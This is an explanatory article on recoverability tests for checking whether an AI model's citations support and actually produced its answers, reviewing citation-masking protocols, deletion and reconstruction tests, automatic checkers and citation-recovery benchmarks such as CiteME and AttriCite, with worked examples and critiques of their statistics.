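# Recoverability tests: hiding cited evidence to check whether it supports a model's explanation

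## What is a recoverability test, and what is it meant to show?

A recoverability test hides part of an explanation, or part of the material behind it, and checks whether a person or a model can restore what is missing. The explanations come from language models, which often answer from a set of retrieved documents (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) and cite particular passages. A reader who sees a citation will tend to assume both that the passage supports the statement and that the model got the statement from it, but these are separate claims. Some tests hide the citation, some hide the cited passage, and some hide the whole input. Papers on all three have called what they measure "faithfulness".

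### The ferry example

In a constructed example, someone asks a model why a ferry service stopped on Tuesday and gives it three passages. Passage A reads, "An engine fault forced the operator to withdraw the ferry on Tuesday morning." Passage B is a storm warning for the same day, and passage C is the timetable. The model answers "an engine fault [A]".

The first question is whether A supports the answer, meaning that it gives good reason to believe the answer. Here it plainly does. Support is a relation between texts, so this would be true even if a person had written the answer or the model had produced it by luck.

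Reading passage A cannot show whether the model used it, because that is a causal question. Engine faults often stop ferries, so a model trained on a lot of news might have given the same answer without any passages, then attached [A] because the words matched. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that sentence. The output is the same whether the model took the fact from the document or learned it in training. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful in this way on questions based on Wikipedia. Conversely, a model can use a passage that doesn't support what it writes, for example if it read A and garbled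 it into "a fire in the engine room [A]".

Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, and citations affect it whether or not they are any good. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants asked a chatbot questions and rated their trust in its replies. The replies had no citations, one, or five, and some participants saw links drawn at random from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though valid ones raised it more. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any.

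Good prose is not much of a guide either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether a model's explanations helped a second model predict the first model's answers to follow-up questions. A stiff template naming the most influential sentence raised exact-match accuracy by about 10 to 17 points, depending on the model under study. When another model rewrote the same attribution method's output as fluent text, the gain was about 2 points.

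### What "faithfulness" refers to

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definition of a faithful explanation, which is one that accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility and conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality can measure only plausibility, since people who already understood the model's reasoning would not need the explanation.

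Jacovi and Goldberg support this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights would be unrelated to what the model relied on. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so will be wrong somewhere.

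Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, keep the general sense of this definition but call the relation "incompletely specified". They prove that any two of three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows which comparison produced it.

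Wallat and colleagues propose that a citation is faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal impact on the statement. Because this definition requires support, the garbled "fire in the engine room [A]" would fail it, even though [A] correctly names the passage the model drew on. The same citation would pass if faithfulness meant only an accurate report of what produced the output.

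Other citation papers drop the causal condition. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, use "citation faithfulness" to mean that the cited passage supports the claim. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, also mean support when they describe attribution as "faithful to the source evidence". Reading passage A is enough to show that the ferry citation is faithful in this sense, but it is not yet known whether the citation is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

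### Checking support

Most work on support starts from Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a standard that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). Its core test, which any speaker can apply, is whether a generic hearer, given a source P and a statement s, would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence. The standard does not cover whether P is true or trustworthy.

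The test works only on what Rashkin and colleagues call a standalone proposition, which is a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know when it was spoken. In their running example, a conversation about the Beatles guitarist George Harrison, the system outputs "He was 25 years old." This fails because a reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails because it doesn't specify when. The test must use the explicature, a paraphrase that carries the sentence's full meaning in context. Here, that is "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." A passage giving his date of birth and the month of release supports this, because a reader can calculate his age from them.

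The ferry answer, "An engine fault", also has to be spelled out, because it is not a full sentence. Its explicature is "The ferry service stopped on Tuesday because of an engine fault", which holds according to A but not according to B or C.

Rashkin and colleagues had annotators work in two stages. Annotators first saw the output and any preceding conversation, without the source, and said whether they could interpret all of the output. They saw the source only if they could, and then judged whether it supported everything in the output. Even a slight change of detail was enough to fail. The order matters because annotators who could see the source tended to be forgiving and to use it to fill gaps in the output.

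Human annotation is slow, so most later work hands the job to an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, write the automated standard as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

r = NLI(C, s)

where C is the text of all the cited passages joined together, s is the sentence that cites them, and r is 1 if s follows from C and 0 if not. (NLI stands for natural language inference, the research name for the task.) As van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, point out, a check of this kind asks whether the source could support the claim and cannot tell whether it caused the claim. Nothing about the model that wrote the answer enters the formula.

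Even for support alone, the method can rank systems fairly well but is unreliable for judging any one citation. In *Attributed Question Answering* (2022), automated scores correlated at 0.96 with human AIS scores across whole systems, but the correlation was much lower and more variable for individual answers. Xu and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.41 with human ratings of single statements, though this must be partly because their raters also weighed things like redundancy and the credibility of the source.

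Checkers also disagree. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared two leading checkers with nearly equal accuracy, 77.4% and 76.2%. On 5 of 14 datasets, both checkers flagged fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged as unsupported. The checkers relied on word overlap, tending to pass unsupported claims that copied the source's wording and to reject supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. Goo and colleagues ran five checkers over identical outputs and got unsupported rates from about 3% to about 18%. They attribute most of the rise to strict checkers rejecting good citations.

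Model judges can also be more lenient than people. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a model judge agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported, and the model was more lenient in 85% of the disagreements. Agreement rose to 75% when the analysis excluded one system whose claims were hard to interpret, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from unclear claims and not from the judge.

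### How missing context defeats the check

The formula uses the sentence s as written, whereas AIS requires its explicature, the meaning it has in context. Xing and colleagues observe that most automated methods skip that step because producing explicatures takes a lot of resources. Xu and colleagues give the example "It establishes the concept of inertia", which one widely used method evaluates without working out what "It" refers to.

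A checker can wrongly pass or wrongly fail a sentence that has lost its context. Suppose the ferry model had written "It stopped because of an engine fault" and cited a report about an airport bus that broke down with an engine fault. An entailment model given only this sentence and the report would probably pass the citation, because "it" could refer to the bus. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which a claim about John Smith's view of government regulation has lost its original context. A checker might find evidence that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, though this evidence does not contradict the original sentence.

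Splitting text into smaller facts, a common way to make checking more precise, can make this worse. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Shortening this to "France has a population of 64.5 million" drops the date and the exclusion. But if the sentence is checked as a whole, it scores zero even when only the year is wrong.

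One remedy is to rewrite each sentence to stand alone before checking it, as *RARR* (2022) does with a model trained for the purpose. It is unclear how much this helps. In *MiniCheck* (2024), rewriting changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but improved the checkers' performance little. *MiniCheck* suggests that checkers already infer the missing context fairly well, particularly when a search step has paired the claim with a passage on the same topic. This is somewhat reassuring for typical cases, but in the bus example the inferred context produces the wrong verdict.

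### Three families of test

Another way to keep the context is to leave the explanation whole and hide only its citation. The annotator must then read each sentence in its surroundings to work out where the citation belongs. The citation masking protocol of Xing and colleagues uses this approach, which is the basis for the first of the three families below.

| Family | What the tester hides | Who restores what | How to read success |
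|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recovery | The citation; the explanation and the passages stay in view | An annotator, human or model, restores the link between statement and source | For the citation |
| Deletion test | The cited span; the rest of the input stays | The model answers again without the span | Against the span's necessity |
| Reconstruction test | The evidence, the input or the model's internal state; the explanation stays | A person or a model rebuilds the hidden item from the explanation | For the explanation's informativeness |

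In the ferry case, citation recovery means deleting "[A]" and asking an annotator which statement, if any, should cite passage A. If the annotator picks "an engine fault", that counts in favour of the citation, because the annotator could match the passage to the statement from the text alone. The test doesn't involve the model that wrote the answer, so the result is evidence about whether the passage supports the statement, but not about whether the model used the passage.

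A deletion test removes passage A and asks the model the question again. If the model still answers "an engine fault" with only the storm warning and the timetable, it did not need A, which counts against an explanation that cites A. If it switches to the storm, A made a difference. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations that quote the input, scores this by how far the model's confidence falls when the quoted text is removed.

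A recoverability test can show different things depending on whether people or the model do the recovering. In a version described in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), people see a review with the explanation's words masked by asterisks and guess whether the review was positive or negative. If the explanation caught everything informative, they should be right about half the time, which is chance. This tests how much a reader can infer from the remaining text. It does not show what the model relied on, though rerunning the model itself might.

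Reconstruction reverses the procedure. Someone who has never seen the passages gets only "an engine fault [A]" and tries to rebuild passage A. They could guess that it reports an engine fault, but they could not recover the day or the operator's decision to withdraw the ferry. They would do far better with a longer explanation that copied out the passage, even if the model had settled on its answer before reading A. In *WeNLEX* (2026), the hidden item is a chest X-ray, which a model regenerates from the written explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) considers the case where the hidden item is a model's internal state, and argues that a description can be good enough to rebuild the state without being right about what the state does.

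## How does citation masking and recovery work, and what did it find?

Citation recovery comes from a protocol that Xing and colleagues designed for explanations of fact-checking verdicts. Annotators try to put a hidden citation marker back where the model had it. If they succeed, they have either matched the cited passage to the sentence or guessed correctly.

### The protocol step by step

Each test starts with a claim, a verdict on it and a numbered list of evidence passages. In one example, the claim is that in 2018 Facebook would donate a dollar for every "share" of a photograph of a sick boy, and the verdict is "false". According to passage 9, Facebook does not base donations on shares or comments, and according to passage 10, the post is an example of a long-running scam. Passage 11 is about how such posts can seem harmless at first.

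A language model receives the claim, the verdict and the passages, and writes a one-paragraph explanation with inline citations such as [9]. Because the researchers supply the verdict, the model only has to justify it, so the test can't show how the model would have reached a verdict itself.

The tester then picks one passage at random and deletes its marker wherever it occurs in the explanation, leaving the other markers in place. An annotator sees the claim, the verdict, the passages and the altered explanation, with the chosen passage highlighted, and clicks on every sentence that should cite it. The annotator can choose several sentences or none.

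To score the answer, let T be the set of sentences that originally carried the marker and A the set that the annotator picked. Then

precision = |A ∩ T| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ T| / |T|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where |A ∩ T| is the number of sentences in both sets. Recall is the share of the original citing sentences that the annotator found, and precision is the share of the annotator's picks that were right. F1 is high only when both are high.

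In the Facebook example, the marker [9] was originally on sentence 2, about Facebook not making donations. The annotator picks sentence 2 and also sentence 4, which describes how benign the post might look. One of the two picks is correct, so precision is 0.5. The annotator found the only citing sentence, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. For one of their summary figures, Xing and colleagues count a citation as "fully attributed" if its F1 is at least 0.6, so this citation qualifies. If the annotator had picked one more wrong sentence, precision would have been 1/3 and F1 0.5, and the citation would not have qualified.

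The answer key is the model's own placement of its citations, which no expert has checked. F1 combines recall and precision, but low scores on the two mean different things. Low recall means that readers would not have cited the passage where the model did, which counts against the citation. If precision is low, readers think the passage belongs on another sentence too. At worst, the explanation is missing a citation there, and the existing citation may still be good.

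### The experiment

The claims came from PolitiHop, a dataset of political claims, each with a verdict and a set of evidence passages. Human annotators had already marked which passages together settle each claim. Xing and colleagues sampled 100 claims and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 write explanations for them. These models date from 2023, so their scores are now of historical interest, but the questions about the method still apply.

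Each model explained each claim twice, once from passages that people had selected and once from passages it had selected itself. The models selected an average of between 4.7 and 6.2 passages per claim, compared with 3.2 for people, and wrote longer explanations from their own selections. GPT-4 selected 75% of the passages that people had selected, but those passages made up only 40% of its selection.

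Five people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, annotated each claim. Xing and colleagues ran nine pilot rounds to find reliable annotators and selected 68. They mixed control questions with known answers into the tasks. Some had exactly one right sentence, and in others the researchers had deleted that sentence, so the correct answer was that none fitted. One wrong answer to a control question disqualified an annotator in the pilots, while in the main study anyone who scored below 70% on these questions had to stop.

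The annotators' training material included a warning against matching passages to sentences by topic. In one practice item, the claim is that the typical anglerfish is seven feet long, and the highlighted passage traces a viral picture to a 2012 Australian Museum exhibit. One sentence of the explanation discusses the same picture but attributes it to a 2021 article and calls the fish an authentic specimen. The correct answer is that no sentence can cite the passage.

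People recovered GPT-4's citations best, with an average F1 of 0.63 (±0.29) for human-selected passages and 0.74 (±0.31) for machine-selected ones. GPT-3.5 scored 0.52 and 0.53, respectively, and LLaMA2 scored 0.49 on both. LLaMA2 often copied the string "[1][2][3]" from its instructions.

Performance can be far worse than the average, as Xing and colleagues conclude from the wide spread, but the scoring makes a wide spread hard to avoid. When only one sentence had the marker, F1 can only be 0, 1 or one of a few values in between, such as 0.67 and 0.5.

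They also describe human-selected and machine-selected evidence as giving generally similar results, which seems hasty for GPT-4. If the spread is a standard deviation over 100 claims, each average has a standard error of about 0.03, and a gap of 0.11 is unlikely to be noise. (This calculation is not in the paper.) So the human annotators seem to have found GPT-4's citations easier to restore when GPT-4 had picked the passages.

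The annotators also rated how helpful each explanation was, from 0 to 100. With human-selected evidence, GPT-3.5 got the highest rating, about 72 compared with 67 for GPT-4, although its citations were harder to recover. As with the random citations in Ding and colleagues' trust study, people's impression of an answer did not reliably indicate how good its citations were.

### Models as annotators

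People tested only one citation per explanation because testing every citation by hand was not feasible. To cover the rest, Xing and colleagues tried two kinds of automatic annotator. An entailment model compared the passage with each sentence of the explanation separately and selected every sentence that followed from the passage. A language model received the passage and all of the explanation's numbered sentences at once, and returned the numbers of the sentences that could cite the passage, or −1 if there were none.

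They measured agreement with people using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. GPT-4 scored 0.65. The other language models, including three small open ones, scored between 0.51 and 0.59. The two entailment models scored 0.34 and 0.29.

Xing and colleagues attribute this difference to context, since the entailment models saw each sentence in isolation. That is plausible and fits the errors described in the previous section, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of context, because the two kinds of annotator also had different tasks. A sentence that adds its own detail does not strictly follow from the passage, but it might still be the obvious place for the citation. Giving one language model the same sentences with and without the surrounding text would test the effect of context more directly.

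The figure of 0.65 is hard to interpret because Xing and colleagues pooled the picks of all five people into one set and merged all wrong picks into a single label. If the right answer is sentence 9, the model picks 7 and 9, and the people pick 5 and 9, the two sets become identical after the merging and count as full agreement. Xing and colleagues calculated it this way because they mainly wanted to know whether the model finds the right sentence when people do.

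Pooling the annotators' selections also pools their mistakes, a side effect the paper doesn't discuss. If each of five annotators independently has a one-in-five chance of adding a wrong sentence, the pooled set will contain a wrong sentence about two-thirds of the time. A model that habitually picks too many sentences will then match the pooled set more closely than it matches any one annotator's selection.

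GPT-4 does seem to pick too many sentences as an annotator. On explanations GPT-4 wrote from human-selected evidence, its F1 was 0.69, close to the 0.63 from human annotators. But its recall was 0.96 and its precision 0.59, compared with 0.67 and 0.62 for people. GPT-4 almost always found the original sentence but usually added something else, while people missed the original sentence fairly often. F1 was highest, at 0.83, with GPT-3.5 as the annotator.

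### Testing every citation

Using GPT-4 as the annotator allowed Xing and colleagues to mask every cited passage in turn. They then calculated the percentage of explanations in which every citation reached the 0.6 threshold. For GPT-4's explanations, this was 31% with human-selected evidence and 9% with machine-selected evidence. With GPT-3.5 as the annotator, the percentages for the same explanations were 66% and 35%. Across all six language models used as annotators, the percentage for GPT-4's explanations with human-selected evidence ranged from 19% to 66%. Because the results depend heavily on the annotator, a statement like "31% of explanations attribute their sources accurately" needs to specify which one was used.

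All six agreed that human-selected evidence was better, the opposite of what people had found for GPT-4's explanations. Xing and colleagues conclude that testing a single citation gives an incomplete picture, but judging by their own numbers, most of the reversal seems to have a different explanation. The table gives each writer's average F1, with human-selected evidence first and machine-selected second.

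| Annotator and setting | GPT-4's explanations | GPT-3.5's explanations | LLaMA2's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one citation | 0.63 / 0.74 | 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| GPT-4, one citation | 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| GPT-4, every citation | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.40 |

For GPT-4's explanations, the order reverses between the first and second rows, which differ only in the annotator. Testing every citation then leaves the gap unchanged at 0.07. For the two weaker models, testing every citation widened GPT-3.5's gap from 0.03 to 0.11 and turned LLaMA2's small advantage for machine-selected evidence into a disadvantage.

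The drop from 31% to 9% also comes partly from the number of citations. An explanation passes only if all of its citations pass, and explanations built on machine-selected evidence have more of them. Suppose that every citation passes independently with the same probability, and that an explanation cites each of its passages. With 3.16 passages on average, a pass rate of 31% corresponds to a probability of about 0.69 per citation. With 5.07 passages, the same probability gives a pass rate of about 15%, so the number of citations alone could account for most of the drop. The same calculation with GPT-3.5 as the annotator predicts a fall from 66% to about 51%, roughly half of the actual fall to 35%. This estimate is crude and isn't from the paper, but it suggests that the pass rates exaggerate how much worse machine-selected evidence is.

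For GPT-4 as a writer, the benefit of human-selected evidence looks even smaller when F1 is split into recall and precision. When GPT-4 tested every citation in its own explanations, recall was 0.96 with human-selected evidence and 0.95 with machine-selected evidence, so the source of the passages made almost no difference to whether the annotator could restore the citations. Precision fell from 0.56 to 0.50. For GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 as writers, recall fell more, from 0.88 to 0.76 and from 0.77 to 0.61, so the claim that human selection helps is better supported for them.

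### Weak points in the design

The low precision has a likely cause that Xing and colleagues do not mention. The prompt for writing the explanations includes the instruction "Ensure that each reason is cited only once" and also forbids citing two passages in one sentence. But explanations often return to a point. If sentence 2 reports a fact from passage 9 and sentence 4 draws on the same fact, a careful annotator will pick both, and the explanation loses precision even though the model followed its instructions. The training material for the human annotators contains such a case, in which two sentences are right answers for one passage and one of them already cites another passage. Some of what the protocol counts as poor attribution therefore comes from a conflict between the instructions for writing explanations and those for annotating them. An easy fix would be to let the model cite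 a passage as often as needed.

Another problem is that the other markers stay visible, so annotators can work by elimination. In a six-sentence explanation that cites three passages, each in a different sentence, a random guess at where the hidden marker belongs is right one time in six. Ruling out the two sentences that still show markers raises the chance to one in four. The opening sentence usually just restates the verdict and the last one often sums up, so an annotator may rule those out too, leaving two candidates. Picking both gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so the annotator reaches the passing score of 0.67 without reading the passage.

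It is unclear how many annotators used elimination. They were warned that several sentences might fit, and the training case showed that a sentence with a visible marker could be correct. But elimination would help most where an explanation cites many passages, so it might partly explain why people did better on GPT-4's explanations from machine-selected evidence, though nobody has tested this.

The automatic version may have the same problem. In the sample prompt that Xing and colleagues print, the tested passage's citation marker is still on the sentence that cites it. The passage appears without its number, so the marker doesn't give away the answer, but the model can see that only two of the five sentences have citations. If the real runs used prompts like this one, the model's task was easier than the protocol intends.

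Xing and colleagues report no chance level. A single random guess among n sentences would be right with probability 1/n, which is too low a baseline for the reasons just given. Moving the markers to random sentences and rerunning the whole test would give a better one. If annotators "recovered" the shuffled citations with an F1 of 0.3, then 0.63 would look much less impressive than it does against zero. Removing all the markers at once would prevent annotators from finding the answer by elimination.

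GPT-4 also judged explanations it had written, but there was little sign that it restored its own citations more easily than other models'. Such a bias could arise if it had the same habits about where citations go when writing and restoring them. People and all six language models ranked GPT-4's explanations first when the evidence was human-selected. F1 was higher with GPT-4 as the annotator than with people, by 0.06 for its own explanations and 0.08 for GPT-3.5's. With machine-selected evidence, GPT-4 scored its own explanations 0.12 lower than people did.

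Even perfect recovery doesn't quite show support. It is good evidence that a passage and a sentence belong together, but somewhat weaker evidence that the passage supports every detail. The model annotators are prompted to choose the "most suitable" sentences, which encourages them to compare the sentences with one another. In the ferry example, a model might write that the service stopped because of "a fire in the engine room [A]". An annotator who has to place passage A, which is about the engine fault, could well choose this sentence because nothing else in the answer is about engines. The anglerfish item trains people to resist this, but the model annotators got no such training.

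### Later methods that keep the context

No later study seems to have repeated the protocol as published. The most similar is *ReCite* (2026), which strips every citation from a paragraph and trains a model to mark each place where one belongs, using 31,118 examples built for the task. Because no citation markers remain, the model cannot work by elimination. *ReCite* also uses a language model to label each place as mandatory or optional, so a missing citation for general background need not count as heavily as one for a specific method or dataset. However, the model only has to find where citations belong, not which sources to cite.

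Most later work keeps the context in another way, by showing it to the judge. In *CiteEval*, Xu and colleagues replace the entailment formula of the previous section with

r = f(C; S, R, Q)

where C is again the set of cited passages, S is everything the system retrieved, R is the full response and Q is the user's question. Seeing S matters because a citation can be the best one available or a poor choice among better ones. In their example, a film script supports a statement about inertia, but a physics book in the same search results would have been a more credible source.

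Human annotators first traced 87% of the response's sentences to the retrieved passages, 9% to reasoning from earlier sentences, 3% to the model's own knowledge, and the remaining few to the user's question. They worked from the text, so these labels do not establish what the model really used. Only sentences traced to the passages need a citation. For those, the annotators listed the edits that would improve the citations, such as deleting a misleading one or adding a missing one, and rated the result from 1 to 5. They left about two-thirds of the citations unchanged and gave 62% of sentences the top rating.

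An automatic version built on GPT-4o follows the same steps. It decides where each sentence came from using a copy of the response with the citations masked, so that the presence of a marker cannot sway the decision. The automatic ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.73 for single statements, compared with the 0.41 mentioned earlier for the standard entailment method. Part of that gain comes from using a stronger model, since an older style of check that also ran on GPT-4o reached 0.61. But accuracy fell substantially when Xu and colleagues removed the step that decides where each sentence came from, so the context seems to contribute as well.

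By this measure, models from 2024 cited well when given ten short passages. GPT-4o scored 0.90 out of 1 and the open model Llama-3-70b scored 0.91, compared with 0.72 for GPT-3.5. Longer responses had more sentences without a citation.

### How well recent systems cite

Citing from the open web is harder. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write research reports, then checked each cited page. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the page supported the facts in the statement that cited it only 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini, the lowest of these models, and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest.

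As the limit on search steps and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links stayed as good as before. Onweller and colleagues suggest that when there are many pages, models lose track of which fact came from which page.

These figures are probably too strict. The checkers applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. They also judged each source separately, so two pages that support a statement only together would both fail. Uncertain verdicts also counted as failures.

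How well a model's citations score depends heavily on how much of each claim they must cover. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of medical guidelines and 222 clinical questions, and told them to back every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of the claims. GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 76%. In nearly all the failures, the quotation supported part of the claim. If partial support counts, Claude Opus 5 scores about 98%.

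When Zhang and colleagues searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read for better quotations, the share of its claims that were fully supported rose from 37% to 85%. So the model's claims were usually fine, but its quotations were too short. A citation recovery test would probably miss this problem, because a reader can match a short quotation to its claim even when the quotation leaves out a dose or a condition.

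Recovery is directly relevant to a problem that Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in everyday use, in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. They collected conversations that 613 people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and repeated some of the questions under controlled conditions. They then split the answers into single claims and looked for the source of each. The citation right after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the system. Often a different citation in the same answer supported the claim, and an annotator restoring markers would notice this kind of misplacement. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in a search result that the answer never cited. A recovery test cannot detect these cases because there is no marker to hide. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support anywhere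 in the results, and these were the least accurate.

Systems that divide the work among several models can lose citations. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three leading open-source research systems, in which some models search and summarise while another assembles the final report. In the best system, 59% of the sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them, compared with 29% in the next and 7% in the weakest. About 70% of the errors in the best system's final reports were citation errors. The model had written something faithful to its notes but had dropped the reference, carried over only part of it, or relied on a note that had none. In the rest, the model had invented content. Invented content accounted for 95% of the errors in the weakest system, which ran on a much smaller model.

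Hirsch and colleagues had people repeat a sample of the automatic judgements. Their labels matched the automatic ones 76% of the time, which is respectable given that the people also disagreed with each other, but figures like these may still contain errors.

The newest models can often detect the fault when asked separately. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers, hid those papers from the search, and asked six systems, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had studied the questions. They sometimes described a cited paper as answering the question entirely or in all but one respect. Of 43 such descriptions, 34 were wrong, but the models rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the cited papers one at a time. The error rate was high partly because the questions were new, so few close matches existed.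 On questions that differed from a published study in only one respect, most such descriptions were right, and the separate checks kept 230 of the 245 correct ones.

A separate check is not reliable everywhere, though. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested 14 model configurations on legal citations. They caught at least 93% of the bad citations in the easy cases, but only 52% to 83% in the hard ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught the most hard cases (83%) but wrongly flagged 12% of good citations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 5%, but it missed nearly half of the hard cases.

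Some systems write the answer first and then look for a source for each statement in a separate step. This amounts to citation recovery with no original marker to compare against. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared this approach with citing while writing, mostly using a small open model. Human reviewers found every claim properly backed in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of the answers with citations added during writing. Adding citations later seems to improve support, at least for small models, though it amounts to post-rationalization by design.

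## How well can models restore citations that human authors chose?

Researchers also test citation recovery on published papers. They remove one citation from a passage, and a system has to search the scholarly literature, rather than a short list of passages, for the paper that the human author cited. The author presumably knew the source, but even a good citation can be hard to restore, so the results give some idea of how far to trust recovery as a measurement.

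### From CiteME to AttriCite

Many passages don't contain enough information to identify the missing paper. Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2024), in *CiteME*, took 50 excerpts from each of four older datasets and judged only 21% of them usable. More than a third were ambiguous, such as a sentence about two unnamed papers that had used deep networks to recommend papers. In others, the citation did not support any particular claim, or the sentence revealed the answer by naming the author or title.

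CiteME introduces a benchmark of the same name, made up of hand-picked excerpts from machine learning papers that each point to a single source. To keep the test difficult, the researchers ran GPT-4o on every excerpt five times without search tools and removed 124 that it could answer from memory, leaving 130.

Twenty experts who had not helped to build the benchmark tried 100 of the excerpts, with up to two minutes for each. They found the right paper 69.7% of the time. CiteAgent, a system that let GPT-4o search for and read papers, found it 35.3% of the time. In half of the failures that Press and colleagues examined, CiteAgent had misunderstood the excerpt. In another 18%, it chose a paper that discussed the right one.

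The human score is not a firm ceiling. When five more experts repeated some of the excerpts, both experts gave the same answer in 71% of cases, and at least one was right in 93%. Both were therefore wrong in only 7% of cases, so both must have been right in at least 64%. This puts average accuracy on the repeated excerpts at about 80%. (The calculation is not in the paper.)

*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) improved on CiteAgent by letting the model search the full text of papers and ask for the sentences around the excerpt. Accuracy with GPT-4o rose from 35% to 45%, and with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 it reached 68.1%. The surrounding sentences made little difference. Another model, Kimi-K2, scored 59.7% with them and 57.7% without. But Press and colleagues had picked excerpts that make sense with little background, so context might matter more for ordinary passages.

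Several of the same researchers then trained a small open model, AttriCite, for this task (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *ATTRICITE*). They also released CiteAlign, a dataset of 7,607 passages from papers at five computer science conferences. They trained AttriCite from Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by having it make groups of eight attempts at each of 350 training passages and rewarding only the attempts that ended with the paper the author had cited. The test used 299 passages from 2025 papers. A system could take at most five actions on each passage, such as running a search, reading a paper or selecting an answer.

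### Searching and choosing

A system can fail because the author's paper never turns up in its searches, or because the paper turns up and the system picks a different one. The AttriCite study separates the two with a simple formula:

accuracy = retrieval recall × selection accuracy

AttriCite made 897 attempts to restore a citation, three for each test passage. The paper the author had cited appeared in the search results in 611 attempts (a retrieval recall of 68.1%), and AttriCite chose it in 536 of those (a selection accuracy of 87.7%). Its overall accuracy was therefore about 59.8%. In 286 of the 361 failures, the search didn't return the cited paper.

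| System | Right paper appeared | Chosen when it appeared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed eight-word query, first result | 35.5% | – | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 58.6% | 84.2% | 49.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | – | – | 49.7% |
| AttriCite | 68.1% | 87.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.9% | 89.8% | 63.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | – | – | 72.0% |

The method in the first row searches for the first eight words of the passage, skipping common ones like "the", and submits the top result, without using a language model. This finds the right citation for more than a third of the passages. None of the systems is among the strongest current models, so the highest score, 72%, is not the limit of what AI can do.

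Training mostly improved search. The rise in retrieval recall alone would have brought accuracy to 57.4%, a gain of about 8 of the 10.4 points. One passage described a model's decision to refuse a harmful request as "mediated by a single direction". The untrained model drifted into searches on the psychology and neuroscience of decision making, while AttriCite kept the passage's distinctive words in its search and found the paper immediately.

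Xing and colleagues' protocol involves no searching, so selection accuracy is the more relevant figure for it. At 84% to 90% accuracy, selecting seems easier than searching, though accuracy was measured only on attempts where the search succeeded, and those passages may have been easier to begin with.

Choi and colleagues also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 once, and it scored 32.8%, below the fixed query. That score is a poor measure of its ability because 154 of the 299 attempts ended in errors, mostly badly formatted replies or running out of actions. The model was right in 67.6% of the attempts that ended with a valid choice, but that figure isn't comparable with the other scores either, because it excludes every passage on which the model failed to finish.

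### How filtering and memory affect the scores

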